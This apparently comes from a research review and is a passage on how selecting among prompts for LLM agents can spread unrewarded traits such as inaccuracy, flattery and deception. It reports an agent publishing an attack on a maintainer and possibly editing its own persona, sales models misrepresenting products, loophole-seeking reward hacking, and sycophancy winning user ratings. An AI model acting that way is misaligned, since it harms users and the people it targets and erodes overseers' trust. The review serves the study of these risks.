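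The two terms can also cancel out. If rewriting pulls the most flattering prompts back toward the model's usual tone, it will remove more flattery as the average rises. Eventually it removes as much per round as selection adds, and the average stops rising even though selection still favors flattering variants.

Some critics, including Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen, have dismissed the equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, true of any population by construction, but argues that it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. Being an identity limits what an operator can do with it. The covariance uses the copies each variant actually left, so a variant that was merely lucky counts as selected, and the operator can detect the luck only by repeating the runs. The equation also can't predict several rounds ahead without further assumptions,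 because it doesn't give the next round's covariance.

### Traits that nobody rewards

In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, Lande and Arnold (1983) analyzed selection on several traits at once. They distinguished selection, which biologists can observe within one generation, from the response in the next generation, which depends on what the offspring inherit. Similarly, flattering agent variants may win a round without making the next round's variants more flattering, if the rewriting between rounds removes the flattery.

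The standard equation for the response is Lande's, which *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* applies to flowers. For two traits it says

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Each β is a selection gradient, the effect of one trait on the number of copies while the other trait stays the same. G₁₁ and G₂₂ measure how much each trait varies among the variants, and G₁₂, which equals G₂₁, measures how much the two vary together. All of these count only differences that pass to the copies, which for prompts means differences due to the text and not to the conversations an agent had.

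If nobody rewards the second trait, β₂ is zero and its equation shrinks to

Δz₂ = G₂₁β₁

Suppose users reward warmth, which testers score out of ten, but don't care whether the agent agrees with false claims. Each additional point of warmth brings 10 percent more copies, so β₁ is 0.1. Warmth has a variance of 4 among the prompts, and its covariance with the percentage of false claims accepted is 6. Warmth then rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points per round, and false agreement rises by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 percentage points. If the covariance were zero, warmth would rise just as fast but false agreement would not change. If the covariance were negative, false agreement would fall.

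Selection changes how common an unrewarded trait is only if that trait is associated with the rewarded one among the variants the operator has. A model might be able to write warm prompts that insist on the facts, but if every warm prompt in this round's test also tells the agent to avoid disagreement, selecting for warmth will select that instruction too. Mutation bias and chance can still change how common a trait is without any such association.

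Some traits spread together only because they were in the same prompt. If a prompt outperforms others because it opens with a good question, operators copy the rest of it too, perhaps including a sentence that tells the agent never to admit uncertainty. A later rewrite can break this association by keeping the question and deleting that sentence. Associations that come from the base model are harder to break, because prompts that increase one behaviour tend to increase the other, however they are worded.

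To find out which of two traits the metric rewards, an operator could borrow a method from *Reproductive success of captively bred and naturally spawned Chinook salmon*. The study regressed breeding success on body size and arrival date together, which separates the direct effect of each, and on each trait alone, which mixes in the effect of the other. An operator could regress return visits on warmth and false agreement in the same way. But the method needs variants in which the two traits don't rise and fall together, and ten rewrites of one prompt may include none.

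### Two arithmetic markets

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues tests this account on language-model agents by repeatedly replacing bankrupt agents with rewritten copies of profitable ones. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic says it keeps constant, and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, they had to solve new arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers switched off the model's separate thinking stage, so an agent could work through the steps only by writing them out in its reply.

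Neither the agents nor the model rewriting their prompts had information about how the market paid, so no agent could have raised its score by planning.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition without money alongside the market that fined errors and the one that charged for tokens. In each round, the program removed two of the twenty agents at random and replaced each with a rewritten copy of a randomly chosen agent. The rewriting instruction was the same as in the markets, so this condition kept mutation and inheritance but removed selection. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds, and corresponding runs used the same questions across conditions.

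| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding prompts with surviving descendants | Agents descended from the most successful founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

Each market produced the trait it rewarded. Surprisingly, accuracy was 10 percent in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market neither penalised nor rewarded wrong answers. It favoured short replies, and an agent that skips the working on a long multiplication usually gets it wrong.

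Lande's equation predicts such a fall if variants with shorter replies also tend to give more wrong answers, and they did. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral condition (0.78) as in the markets (0.82 and 0.81), so it comes from how the model does arithmetic, not from selection.

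The evolved prompts are easy to read. In the market that fined errors, they included instructions to work step by step and double-check. In the market that charged for tokens, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". None of these lines is an instruction to give wrong answers, and an operator checking the prompts for signs of trouble might take them for ordinary cost-saving.

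The payments help to explain why the second market narrowed so sharply. In the market that fined errors, an agent earned 100 units per answer and lost 500 per error, so it broke even at 80 percent accuracy. By the end, the average agent was making a profit and few went bankrupt. In the second market, which charged for tokens, an agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens per answer to break even. The average agent still used 160 in the last round and lost 60 units each time, so agents continued to be replaced. In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from one founding prompt, which didn't happen in any neutral run.

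But chance alone also had a large effect. In the neutral condition, random removal eliminated about two-thirds of the founding lines within 25 rounds, and the largest line made up nearly a third of the final agents.

### What the neutral condition adds

Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where survival was random, so selection may not explain the whole rise from 37 to 94 percent. Pilgrim and colleagues report that the 29-point rise is not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.039 before correction for the twelve tests they ran and 0.117 after. With only ten runs, there could still be a sizeable mutation bias, and they say they can't rule one out. For example, a model asked to vary an arithmetic prompt may well tend to add advice about careful working.

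Comparing the conditions is therefore more informative than looking at the change within each. In the last round, the agents penalized for errors were 27 points more accurate than the neutral ones (p = 0.041). The agents penalized for token use were 57 points less accurate than the neutral ones (p = 0.005) and used far fewer tokens (p = 0.002). If rewriting pushes prompts toward longer working, selection for short answers had to overcome that push, which makes this group's lower accuracy the strongest result in the experiment.

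The increase in token use when errors were fined is less certain. Agents fined for errors ended at 443 tokens and neutral agents at 383, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.212). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the other three of the four changes to selection and leave this one open.

The neutral condition replaced about 48 agents per run, roughly as many as the market that charged for tokens, but the market that fined errors replaced only about 19. Prompts in the neutral condition were therefore rewritten many more times than prompts in the market that fined errors, so any bias had more chances to accumulate. Subtracting the neutral rise from the rise in that market may understate the effect of selection there.

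Pilgrim and colleagues list other limits. They used one model and one kind of task, and chose the rewriting instruction, the number of agents and the number of rounds after a pilot. The two markets differ in two ways, since one fines errors and makes tokens free, while the other charges for tokens and doesn't fine errors. The agents never trade or communicate. They also picked arithmetic knowing that written working improves accuracy, so the experiment confirms that selection can act through a known link. It doesn't measure how often operators would run into links they hadn't foreseen.

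Cost pressure of this kind is realistic, since most operators pay for tokens, but most would also notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. The same mechanism would be more dangerous in work that customers rarely check, such as summaries of long documents, where a cheap but wrong summary looks much like a correct one.

### Generosity among agents that know the rules

An earlier experiment shows how hard the result is to interpret without a neutral condition. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round the program paired the agents at random, and one of each pair chose how much to give up, with the other receiving double that amount. Everyone did well if everyone gave, but each agent kept more by giving nothing. No pair met twice, so a generous agent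 could profit only through its reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as a donor, and what earlier partners had given, up to three rounds back.

After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modified those strategies to write their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs on each of three models.

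The outcome depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth, the measure of cooperation, grew strongly in three runs out of five. With GPT-4o, it declined slightly in all five. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and in several runs cooperation increased and then collapsed. When agents could also punish others, Claude agents hardly did so and became richer on average, while Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer.

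Starting conditions may also have mattered. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 percent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are little evidence for a threshold.

They considered several explanations for the difference between models. Claude agents might start out more generous, or they might be better at withholding help from selfish agents, so that generous ones survive. In six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out. The third explanation is mutation bias. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. This change belongs to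 the second term of the Price equation and could raise or lower generosity even if survival were random.

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they didn't test this, and propose comparing the strategies of new agents against a fixed set of existing ones. Another test would be to pick the six survivors at random, show their strategies to the new agents in the same way, and see whether generosity still changed.

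The agents in the donor game were also told that the best-performing half would survive, and new agents were told which strategies had scored well. They could reason about how to win, so the experiment mixed selection with deliberate revision. Its clearest lesson for operators is that the same rules can push agents built on different base models in opposite directions. A finding that selection makes one model more flattering would therefore be weak evidence that it does the same to another.

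### From arithmetic to flattery, spam and deception

Pilgrim and colleagues show that selection among prompts on a fixed model can change behaviour a great deal within 25 rounds and can damage a quality that the metric ignores, even if neither the agents nor the rewriting model has information about what is rewarded. The donor game provides no comparable proof, because nobody separated the effects of selection from those of rewriting.

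Neither experiment could have produced flattery, because no user held an opinion that an agent could endorse. For flattery to spread as wrong answers did, a metric such as return visits would have to reward a trait that correlates with flattery across the available prompts. Warmth is an obvious candidate, but an arithmetic task can't show how strongly warmth and flattery are correlated. The rewriting model might also reduce flattery if it was trained to avoid sycophancy. Detecting that effect would require a neutral condition with the same model and the same kind of prompt.

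The wrong answers in the token market aren't deception either, because an agent that guesses a product without calculating it has no correct result to contradict. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a bidding experiment in which agents began misrepresenting their abilities, but those agents rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on results, so the experiment tested self-revision rather than selection alone.

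Spam could not emerge because every agent answered exactly one question per round, and a copy inherited only its parent's system prompt. On a social platform, whether an agent spams depends heavily on its posting schedule, which is part of the scaffold. Selection could favour frequent posting only if operators tried different schedules and copied them along with the prompts.

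## How far prompt changes can move a fixed model

Selection can only choose among the behaviours that different prompts produce from one model. The arithmetic agents ranged from guessing without any written working to writing out each problem carefully. An agent on a social platform can vary in many more ways, and how much a prompt can change its behaviour depends on the base model.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

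Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured some of this variation on a live site in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, starting a session for each about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. All thirteen had the same checklist, which told them to answer replies, comment on three posts, upvote what they found interesting and write a post if they had something to say.

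One control agent used OpenClaw's default files and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four other agents had a different persona in SOUL.md, four had a different base model, and four had a different AGENTS.md, the file that set how freely they could act and whether they kept memories.

| What differed | Mean words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Submolts visited |
|---|---|---|---|
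| Nothing (control) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Persona | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Base model | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

Changing the persona changed average length by a factor of 28, while switching the model to Claude Opus 4.7 raised it from the control's 92 words to 216. But much of the range across personas reflects instructions in the persona files. Oracle, which averaged 9 words, was told that one precise sentence is better than a paragraph, and Explainer, which averaged 261, was told to answer every question completely. The result shows that Gemini keeps following instructions about length over hundreds of sessions, but not how much length would vary among prompts that never mention it.

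The disagreement counts are more relevant to flattery. Contrarian, whose persona valued views nobody else had voiced, used about four times as many disagreement phrases per sentence as Mirror, whose persona was to make others feel understood. Both ran on the same model. Selecting such agents on a metric that favors agreeable replies could therefore move the group toward less pushback. But the list of phrases includes "but" and "however", so the count doesn't show whether Mirror accepted false claims. Mirror's persona file also forbade sycophancy.

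The agents in the table differed in the one-line instruction that began each session, as well as in their model. The control agent's instruction was to engage according to its SOUL.md personality, while the instruction for the four agents on other models was only to engage with the platform. That difference might account for some of the gap between the control agent's 92 words and the highest figure, 216. The four agents with the same instruction still ranged from 96 to 216 words.

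A bigger problem is that Wilson and colleagues ran only one agent of each kind. The 400 sessions aren't 400 independent tests, because most agents carried their history from one session to the next, and one long argument could affect a whole week. For example, Ghost, which had cautious rules and no memory, visited eleven submolts, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that agents without memory don't settle into favourite communities. But Drifter, which also had no memory, visited only five, fewer than the eight visited by Maverick, which had the same freedom to act as Drifter and a working memory. Running several identical copies of each agent would have shown how much of this variation was chance.

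The paper lists its limitations as Moltbook's youth and small size, the one-week window, maths puzzles that kept some posts from appearing, rate limits, and OpenClaw's automatic summarising of old sessions. It doesn't list the missing copies, which matter little for a difference as large as 9 words against 261 but a lot for the smaller differences.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Wilson and colleagues blocked all thirteen agents from editing their own SOUL.md files because of an incident in February 2026. They cite it as a documented case of personality drift, though the incident is described more cautiously in the primary account.

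Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. When Shambaugh closed the request, the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh said closing the request was routine, because matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to be involved in any new code (Daring Fireball, *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece*, 2026).

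The agent was named MJ Rathbun, and its anonymous operator later came forward and shared its persona file. Shambaugh reprints the file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, and to prefer "charm over cruelty". No line mentions retaliation. The operator claimed to have sent mostly messages of five to ten words and not to have read the attack before it went online.

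It is unclear whether the agent wrote its own combative lines. OpenClaw's default file invites an agent to update it, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. Some lines read like a language model's writing, but others contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" The agent could also have written many of the lines in response to one short request from the operator, like the rewriting prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide.

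Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The 75 percent covers both a persona written by the operator and one edited by the agent, and he thought a mixture of the two was most likely. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the agent edited its own persona.

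Selection played no part, since there was one agent with no rivals and no score. The case is relevant because a file containing a page of plain English, with no sign of jailbreaking, apparently accompanied behaviour that most operators would never have asked for. It is hard to say how much the file contributed, because the operator had switched between models from several providers and nobody has shown that the same file would produce such a post again.

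### What picking the best of n can do

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, provides a way to compare prompt changes with training. The paper sets out three ways to raise a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. All three can exploit a proxy gap, which is

gap = average score on the metric − average true quality

with both on the same scale. A gap isn't always harmful. If a metric gives every answer 0.2 points too many, the gap is 0.2, but the best answer still comes out on top. The trouble starts when the metric overrates some answers more than others, as in a production system that Wahi describes, where a rewritten prompt gained points by adopting the judging model's vocabulary.

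Wahi uses "selection" to mean best-of-n, which is narrower than choosing among agent variants. In best-of-n, a model writes n answers to the same question, a scorer rates them, and the user gets the top one. An operator who keeps the best of n rewritten prompts applies the same method to prompts.

To measure how far either procedure moves behaviour, Wahi uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

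D = Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the chance of output y before optimisation and q(y) the chance afterwards. D is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat, because it uses the natural logarithm. For best-of-n there is an upper limit, which Beirami and colleagues proved:

D ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The limit can be calculated from the ranks of the answers. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that a given answer beats. For a single sampled answer, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of n answers has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of this density over the best answers gives exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 1.4 nats for ten answers and only 5.9 for a thousand.

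Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as common as it was. If a model lies in 1 answer in 1,000, picking the best of ten can raise that to 1 in 100 at most, even if the scorer always ranks the lie highest.

This protection is much weaker for prompts. Suppose a rewriting model adds the line "always agree with the customer" in 1 rewrite out of 1,000. An operator who keeps the best of ten rewrites will end up with that line at most 1 percent of the time, but when it is selected, it affects every conversation from then on. The limit applies only to which rewrite is selected, not to how that rewrite changes the agent's answers. Wahi notes that a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal while a long addition changes little, so counting edited words can't replace measuring behaviour.

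Repeated rounds weaken the protection further. Each round starts from the last winner, and KL divergences don't add up like distances. Even if no single round exceeded 1.4 nats, the operator can't tell from this how far the tenth winner is from the original prompt.

### Why a small change can be the worse one

Danger does not always grow with the distance a prompt moves a model, so an operator can't set a maximum distance and ignore everything below it. In Wahi's counterexample, a model gives one of three replies with equal probability. All three are worth nothing to the reader, but the metric wrongly gives the second a full point, so the gap between the average score and the average value to the reader starts at 0.33.

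One change moves the chances to 70, 15 and 15 percent, a divergence of 0.280 nats. The gap falls to 0.15 because the agent uses the overrated reply less often. Another change moves the chances to 33.3, 40 and 26.7 percent. The divergence is only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as much, yet the gap rises to 0.40. The effect on the gap depends on whether the change shifts the agent toward replies the metric overrates.

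Distance limits the damage, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. If the metric's error always stays within a range of width M, the gap can change by at most M√(D/2). When both scores lie between 0 and 1, M can be as large as 2, and the limit for best-of-ten is then 2 × √0.70, or 1.67. This excludes almost nothing, because the gap always lies between −1 and 1 and so can never change by more than 2.

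### Five answers and a flawed metric

Wahi then gives an example in which selection first helps and later harms. A model can give five answers, a to e. One metric overrates the two rarest answers, and another overrates the most common one.

| Answer | Starting chance | True quality | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
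| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, average true quality is 0.3085. Under metric A, the chance that c wins a best-of-n contest is the chance that all n answers score no higher than c, minus the chance that all of them score below it:

0.96ⁿ − 0.80ⁿ

For n = 8 this is 0.721 − 0.168, so c wins 55 percent of the time instead of its original 16. The same calculation for the other answers gives these averages:

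| Answers per contest | Average on metric A | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With few candidates, selection mostly filters out the worthless answer a, and the user usually gets c, the best answer. With more candidates, d and e turn up often enough to beat c. At a hundred candidates, true quality is slightly lower than at the start, and with still more, the user nearly always gets e. An operator who watched only the metric would see steady improvement throughout.

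Selecting by Metric B causes harm from the start, because the answer it overrates is already common. Picking the higher-scoring of just two answers cuts true quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

Wahi also includes a rough stand-in for prompt changes, which can tilt the chances of the five answers in one direction by a limited amount. Under metric A, this limit keeps the agent from always choosing e, and true quality ends at 0.603. Under metric B, the same limit doesn't stop true quality from falling to about 0.042. Real prompts don't follow this formula, and Wahi invented the five answers to make the mechanism visible, so the figures don't indicate how often real metrics go wrong. But they show that a restricted method can still do great damage if the metric errs on behavior close to what the agent already does.

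### Finding behaviour that is rare

How soon a search comes across a rare behaviour depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt produces it with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If something happens on average once in 1,000 tries, the chance of seeing it at least once in a thousand tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The chance is 1 percent with ten tries, and reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000. An operator who tests ten rewrites a week would need nearly two years to test a thousand, while a thousand operators could test that many at once by trying one each. The operator with the better variant would still have to notice its higher score and keep it, which chance often prevents.

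Wahi points out that a language model normally gives every permitted text some chance, so strictly speaking, training doesn't make impossible behaviour possible. But if a behaviour has a one-in-a-billion chance per draw, only about one in a million searches of a thousand draws will find it, and an operator can treat it as absent. Training can make such behaviour common through many small changes to the weights. A prompt can sometimes do so in one step, if its writer happens to describe the behaviour.

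Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested how many loopholes a fixed model finds compared with one in training. They built simulated sets of rules for fields such as finance and healthcare, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had to propose plans that would score well under the original rules, but was not told to look for loopholes.

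Every method got the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning, which changes weights to make high-scoring plans more likely, rediscovered 61 percent of the historical loopholes. Three methods kept the weights fixed. Sampling all the plans in one batch found 54 percent, the prompt-search tool EvoPrompt found 53 percent, and repeated prompting with a growing list of loopholes already closed found 43 percent. On these rules, the unchanged model could also find most of the loopholes that training found.

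The same paper reports a larger gap in a social-media example, where reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting. Wahi warns against treating that figure as a general multiplier. The plans were formally within the rules, so these results concern loophole-seeking and don't measure how often models deceive.

### What safety training removes

Before release, AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. This training makes some behaviours rarer under nearly every prompt, so selection has fewer instances of them to choose from. If it cuts a behaviour from 1 reply in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 replies falls from about 63 percent to about 1 percent. Training can also limit which prompts operators test, because a model that rewrites prompts may decline to add a line telling an agent to deceive customers.

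Prompt changes affect a model unevenly because refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. Liu and colleagues found that models refused openly harmful prompts but seldom refused tasks that looked like harmless reward maximisation. Raising sales looks equally harmless, so a sales agent told to pitch confidently and not mention drawbacks may keep selling, while one told to lie may refuse, sell nothing and be eliminated. Over several rounds, selection could favour wording that avoids refusals, even if no operator intended it. Liu and colleagues didn't test this with sales agents, so it remains an inference.

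The matplotlib case is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it. MJ Rathbun published an attack after a routine rejection. Shambaugh thought that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked on their websites. The persona, the situation or whichever model was running at the time could explain the difference. An operator can also switch to a base model with weaker safety training.

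Flattery and mild exaggeration probably survive safety training better than outright fraud, since they resemble ordinary politeness and advertising. Even a direct instruction to be truthful doesn't eliminate dishonesty, so selection can still favour it. Two small models told to stay true to a product description misrepresented the product in about 1 and 2 percent of their sales pitches, before anyone had optimised them for sales.

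### When the weights change: *Moloch's Bargain*

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the best-known experiment on language models competing for an audience, starts from those rates. The experiment trained the models' weights, so it serves here as a comparison with selection among prompts.

El and Zou used the open models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements based on the biographies of congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. The model wrote two messages for each product, biography or article. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people, each with a different short biography, who gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred.

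In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority chose and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience members' thoughts. Both methods begin with a best-of-two selection, but then use the winning message to update the model's weights. They tested the resulting models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check each message for harmful content.

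Text feedback raised the models' share of wins against their untrained versions by 0.5 to 5.9 points above an even 50 percent in sales, 3.0 to 4.9 in elections and 2.4 to 7.5 on social media. Harmful content changed as follows:

| Task and content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% |
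| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Behaviour got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, although the prompts told the models to stay faithful to the facts. But the relative increases that El and Zou emphasise often start from low base rates. Qwen's misrepresentation rose 40 percent, for example, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13. El and Zou also count any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source as disinformation, which includes both inflated death tolls and harmless estimates.

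The abstract pairs some figures that come from different training methods or models. It reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Llama made that gain with rejection fine-tuning, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent, while the 14.0 percent rise comes from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

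Success and harm didn't always go together. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales improved by less than a tenth of a point while its misrepresentation rose by 57 percent. That rise could be chance or a side effect of the training itself. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones and with each other, but they had no neutral condition, such as a model trained on randomly chosen messages.

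Results were more mixed with a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 18 percent, as did populism, by 19 percent, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 percent.

The gain in sales carried over to people. They saw pairs of product descriptions and chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. The reported p-value somewhat overstates the strength of this evidence, because the significance test treated the 925 judgments as independent when they came from 38 people and 49 products. These people also had nothing at stake and could not discover that a case described as silicone was made of something else.

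An operator can't use these percentages to predict what selection among prompts will do, because El and Zou used each preferred message to update the model's weights, which an operator choosing among prompts can't do. Updating the weights can also weaken safety training. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues in which training on narrow, unsafe data made models behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Selection among prompts leaves the safety training in place, which is a reason to expect smaller effects.

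There is also reason to expect larger effects. A prompt that tells an agent to name an attractive material in every pitch could raise misrepresentation far beyond 2.6 percent in a single round, if that line were selected. Measuring how often such lines are selected would require running El and Zou's three tasks with fixed weights, copying the prompts with the highest sales, votes or likes, alongside a neutral line.

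## Whether selection by ratings and return visits produces flattery

Selecting variants by user approval can increase flattery only if the variants that flatter more get better ratings or more return visits. In the Price equation, this is a positive covariance between flattery and the number of copies. Several research groups have measured parts of this relationship. Most built their chatbots much as an operator would, by giving one model different system prompts. They usually call the trait sycophancy, which covers undeserved agreement as well as undeserved praise.

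### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned one of two versions of the chatbot. One had a system prompt to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had a prompt to treat them as the reverse. On seven-point scales, people who got the approving version rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points higher (9 percent) and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher (13 percent).

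The differences were larger when people read a single written reply to an imagined conflict. Among 804 readers, the differences were 0.64 points for quality and 0.83 for likely return. The journal version in *Science* (2026) added a repeat with 801 readers, which found differences of 0.90 for quality and 0.96 for likely return. These reading experiments fit the definition of flattery better than the live chats do, because the conflicts came from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Nobody established who was at fault in the live chats, so the approving chatbot may sometimes have been right.

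An operator could detect a difference of this size quite easily. The confidence interval around the 0.61 points runs from 0.33 to 0.88, which implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 2 points. For a survey question, the number of people needed per variant is roughly

n ≈ 2 × 7.84 × (2.0 / 0.61)² ≈ 170

That is far fewer than the 31,000 exposures needed to tell an upvote rate of 5.0 percent from one of 5.5 percent. If flattery raises ratings this much, even a small operator who surveys users could reliably select for it.

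But few operators would test these two variants against each other, since one of them condemned every user. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The 13 percent advantage is therefore between two extremes, and the advantage between two prompts that an operator might seriously consider is probably smaller. The participants also only said they would return, and nobody checked whether they did.

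In the experiment with 804 readers, half of the replies had a warm, informal style and half a machine-like one. Taking the reader's side clearly raised rated quality and likely return, but style made no detectable difference to either. Flattery may therefore not need to accompany a warm style to spread, because people reward the agreement itself.

An operator may not be able to detect flattery from user feedback. Participants called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often when it flattered them as when it criticised them. After the live chats, the flattered group was more convinced of being right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A satisfaction score would not show either effect.

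### Compared with a neutral agent

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot as well as a sycophantic and a challenging one. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to support the user's views, the neutral one to give several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one to offer counterarguments. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. In one experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. They picked the sycophantic chatbot 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance.

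Suppose an operator starts with equal numbers of the three and copies them in proportion to these choices. The odds of the sycophantic variant go from 1 to 2, or 0.5, to

0.546 / 0.454 ≈ 1.20

so they multiply by about 2.4 in one round. If the advantage stayed the same, the sycophantic variant would make up about 74 percent of the agents after two rounds and 87 percent after three. That is much faster than the 10 percent advantage in the earlier examples, though it rests on a choice that people made once, after short chats.

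People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (by 0.73), but there was no detectable difference on practical information and new perspectives (0.07). An operator who asks users whether they felt understood would therefore probably select for flattery, but asking whether they learned anything useful might not.

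In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that users tired of flattery. Such fatigue might be expected, and it would limit flattery's spread. Some participants talked to no chatbot, while the others had a conversation every other day with the version assigned to them. The sycophantic chatbot kept its lead in perceived helpfulness, and the feeling of being understood grew faster with it than with the neutral one, even though the software wiped the chat history after every session. Three weeks is a short time to use a companion app, however.

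The same people also said whether they would rather take personal advice from the chatbot or from friends and family. Most still leaned toward friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) weaker with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. An operator would need about 430 people per variant to detect an effect that small. The study could not measure voluntary return visits because it fixed the timetable in advance.

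### When more flattery stops paying

Two other 2026 experiments included a chatbot with ordinary default behaviour, and in both of them extra flattery earned nothing.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 people for decisions such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or dividing a sum with a stranger. Before some of these decisions, participants talked for a few minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The baseline prompt imitated a consumer product like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic prompt added only an instruction to help the user feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. This raised the share of the chatbot's arguments favouring the user's leaning from 62 to 77 percent.

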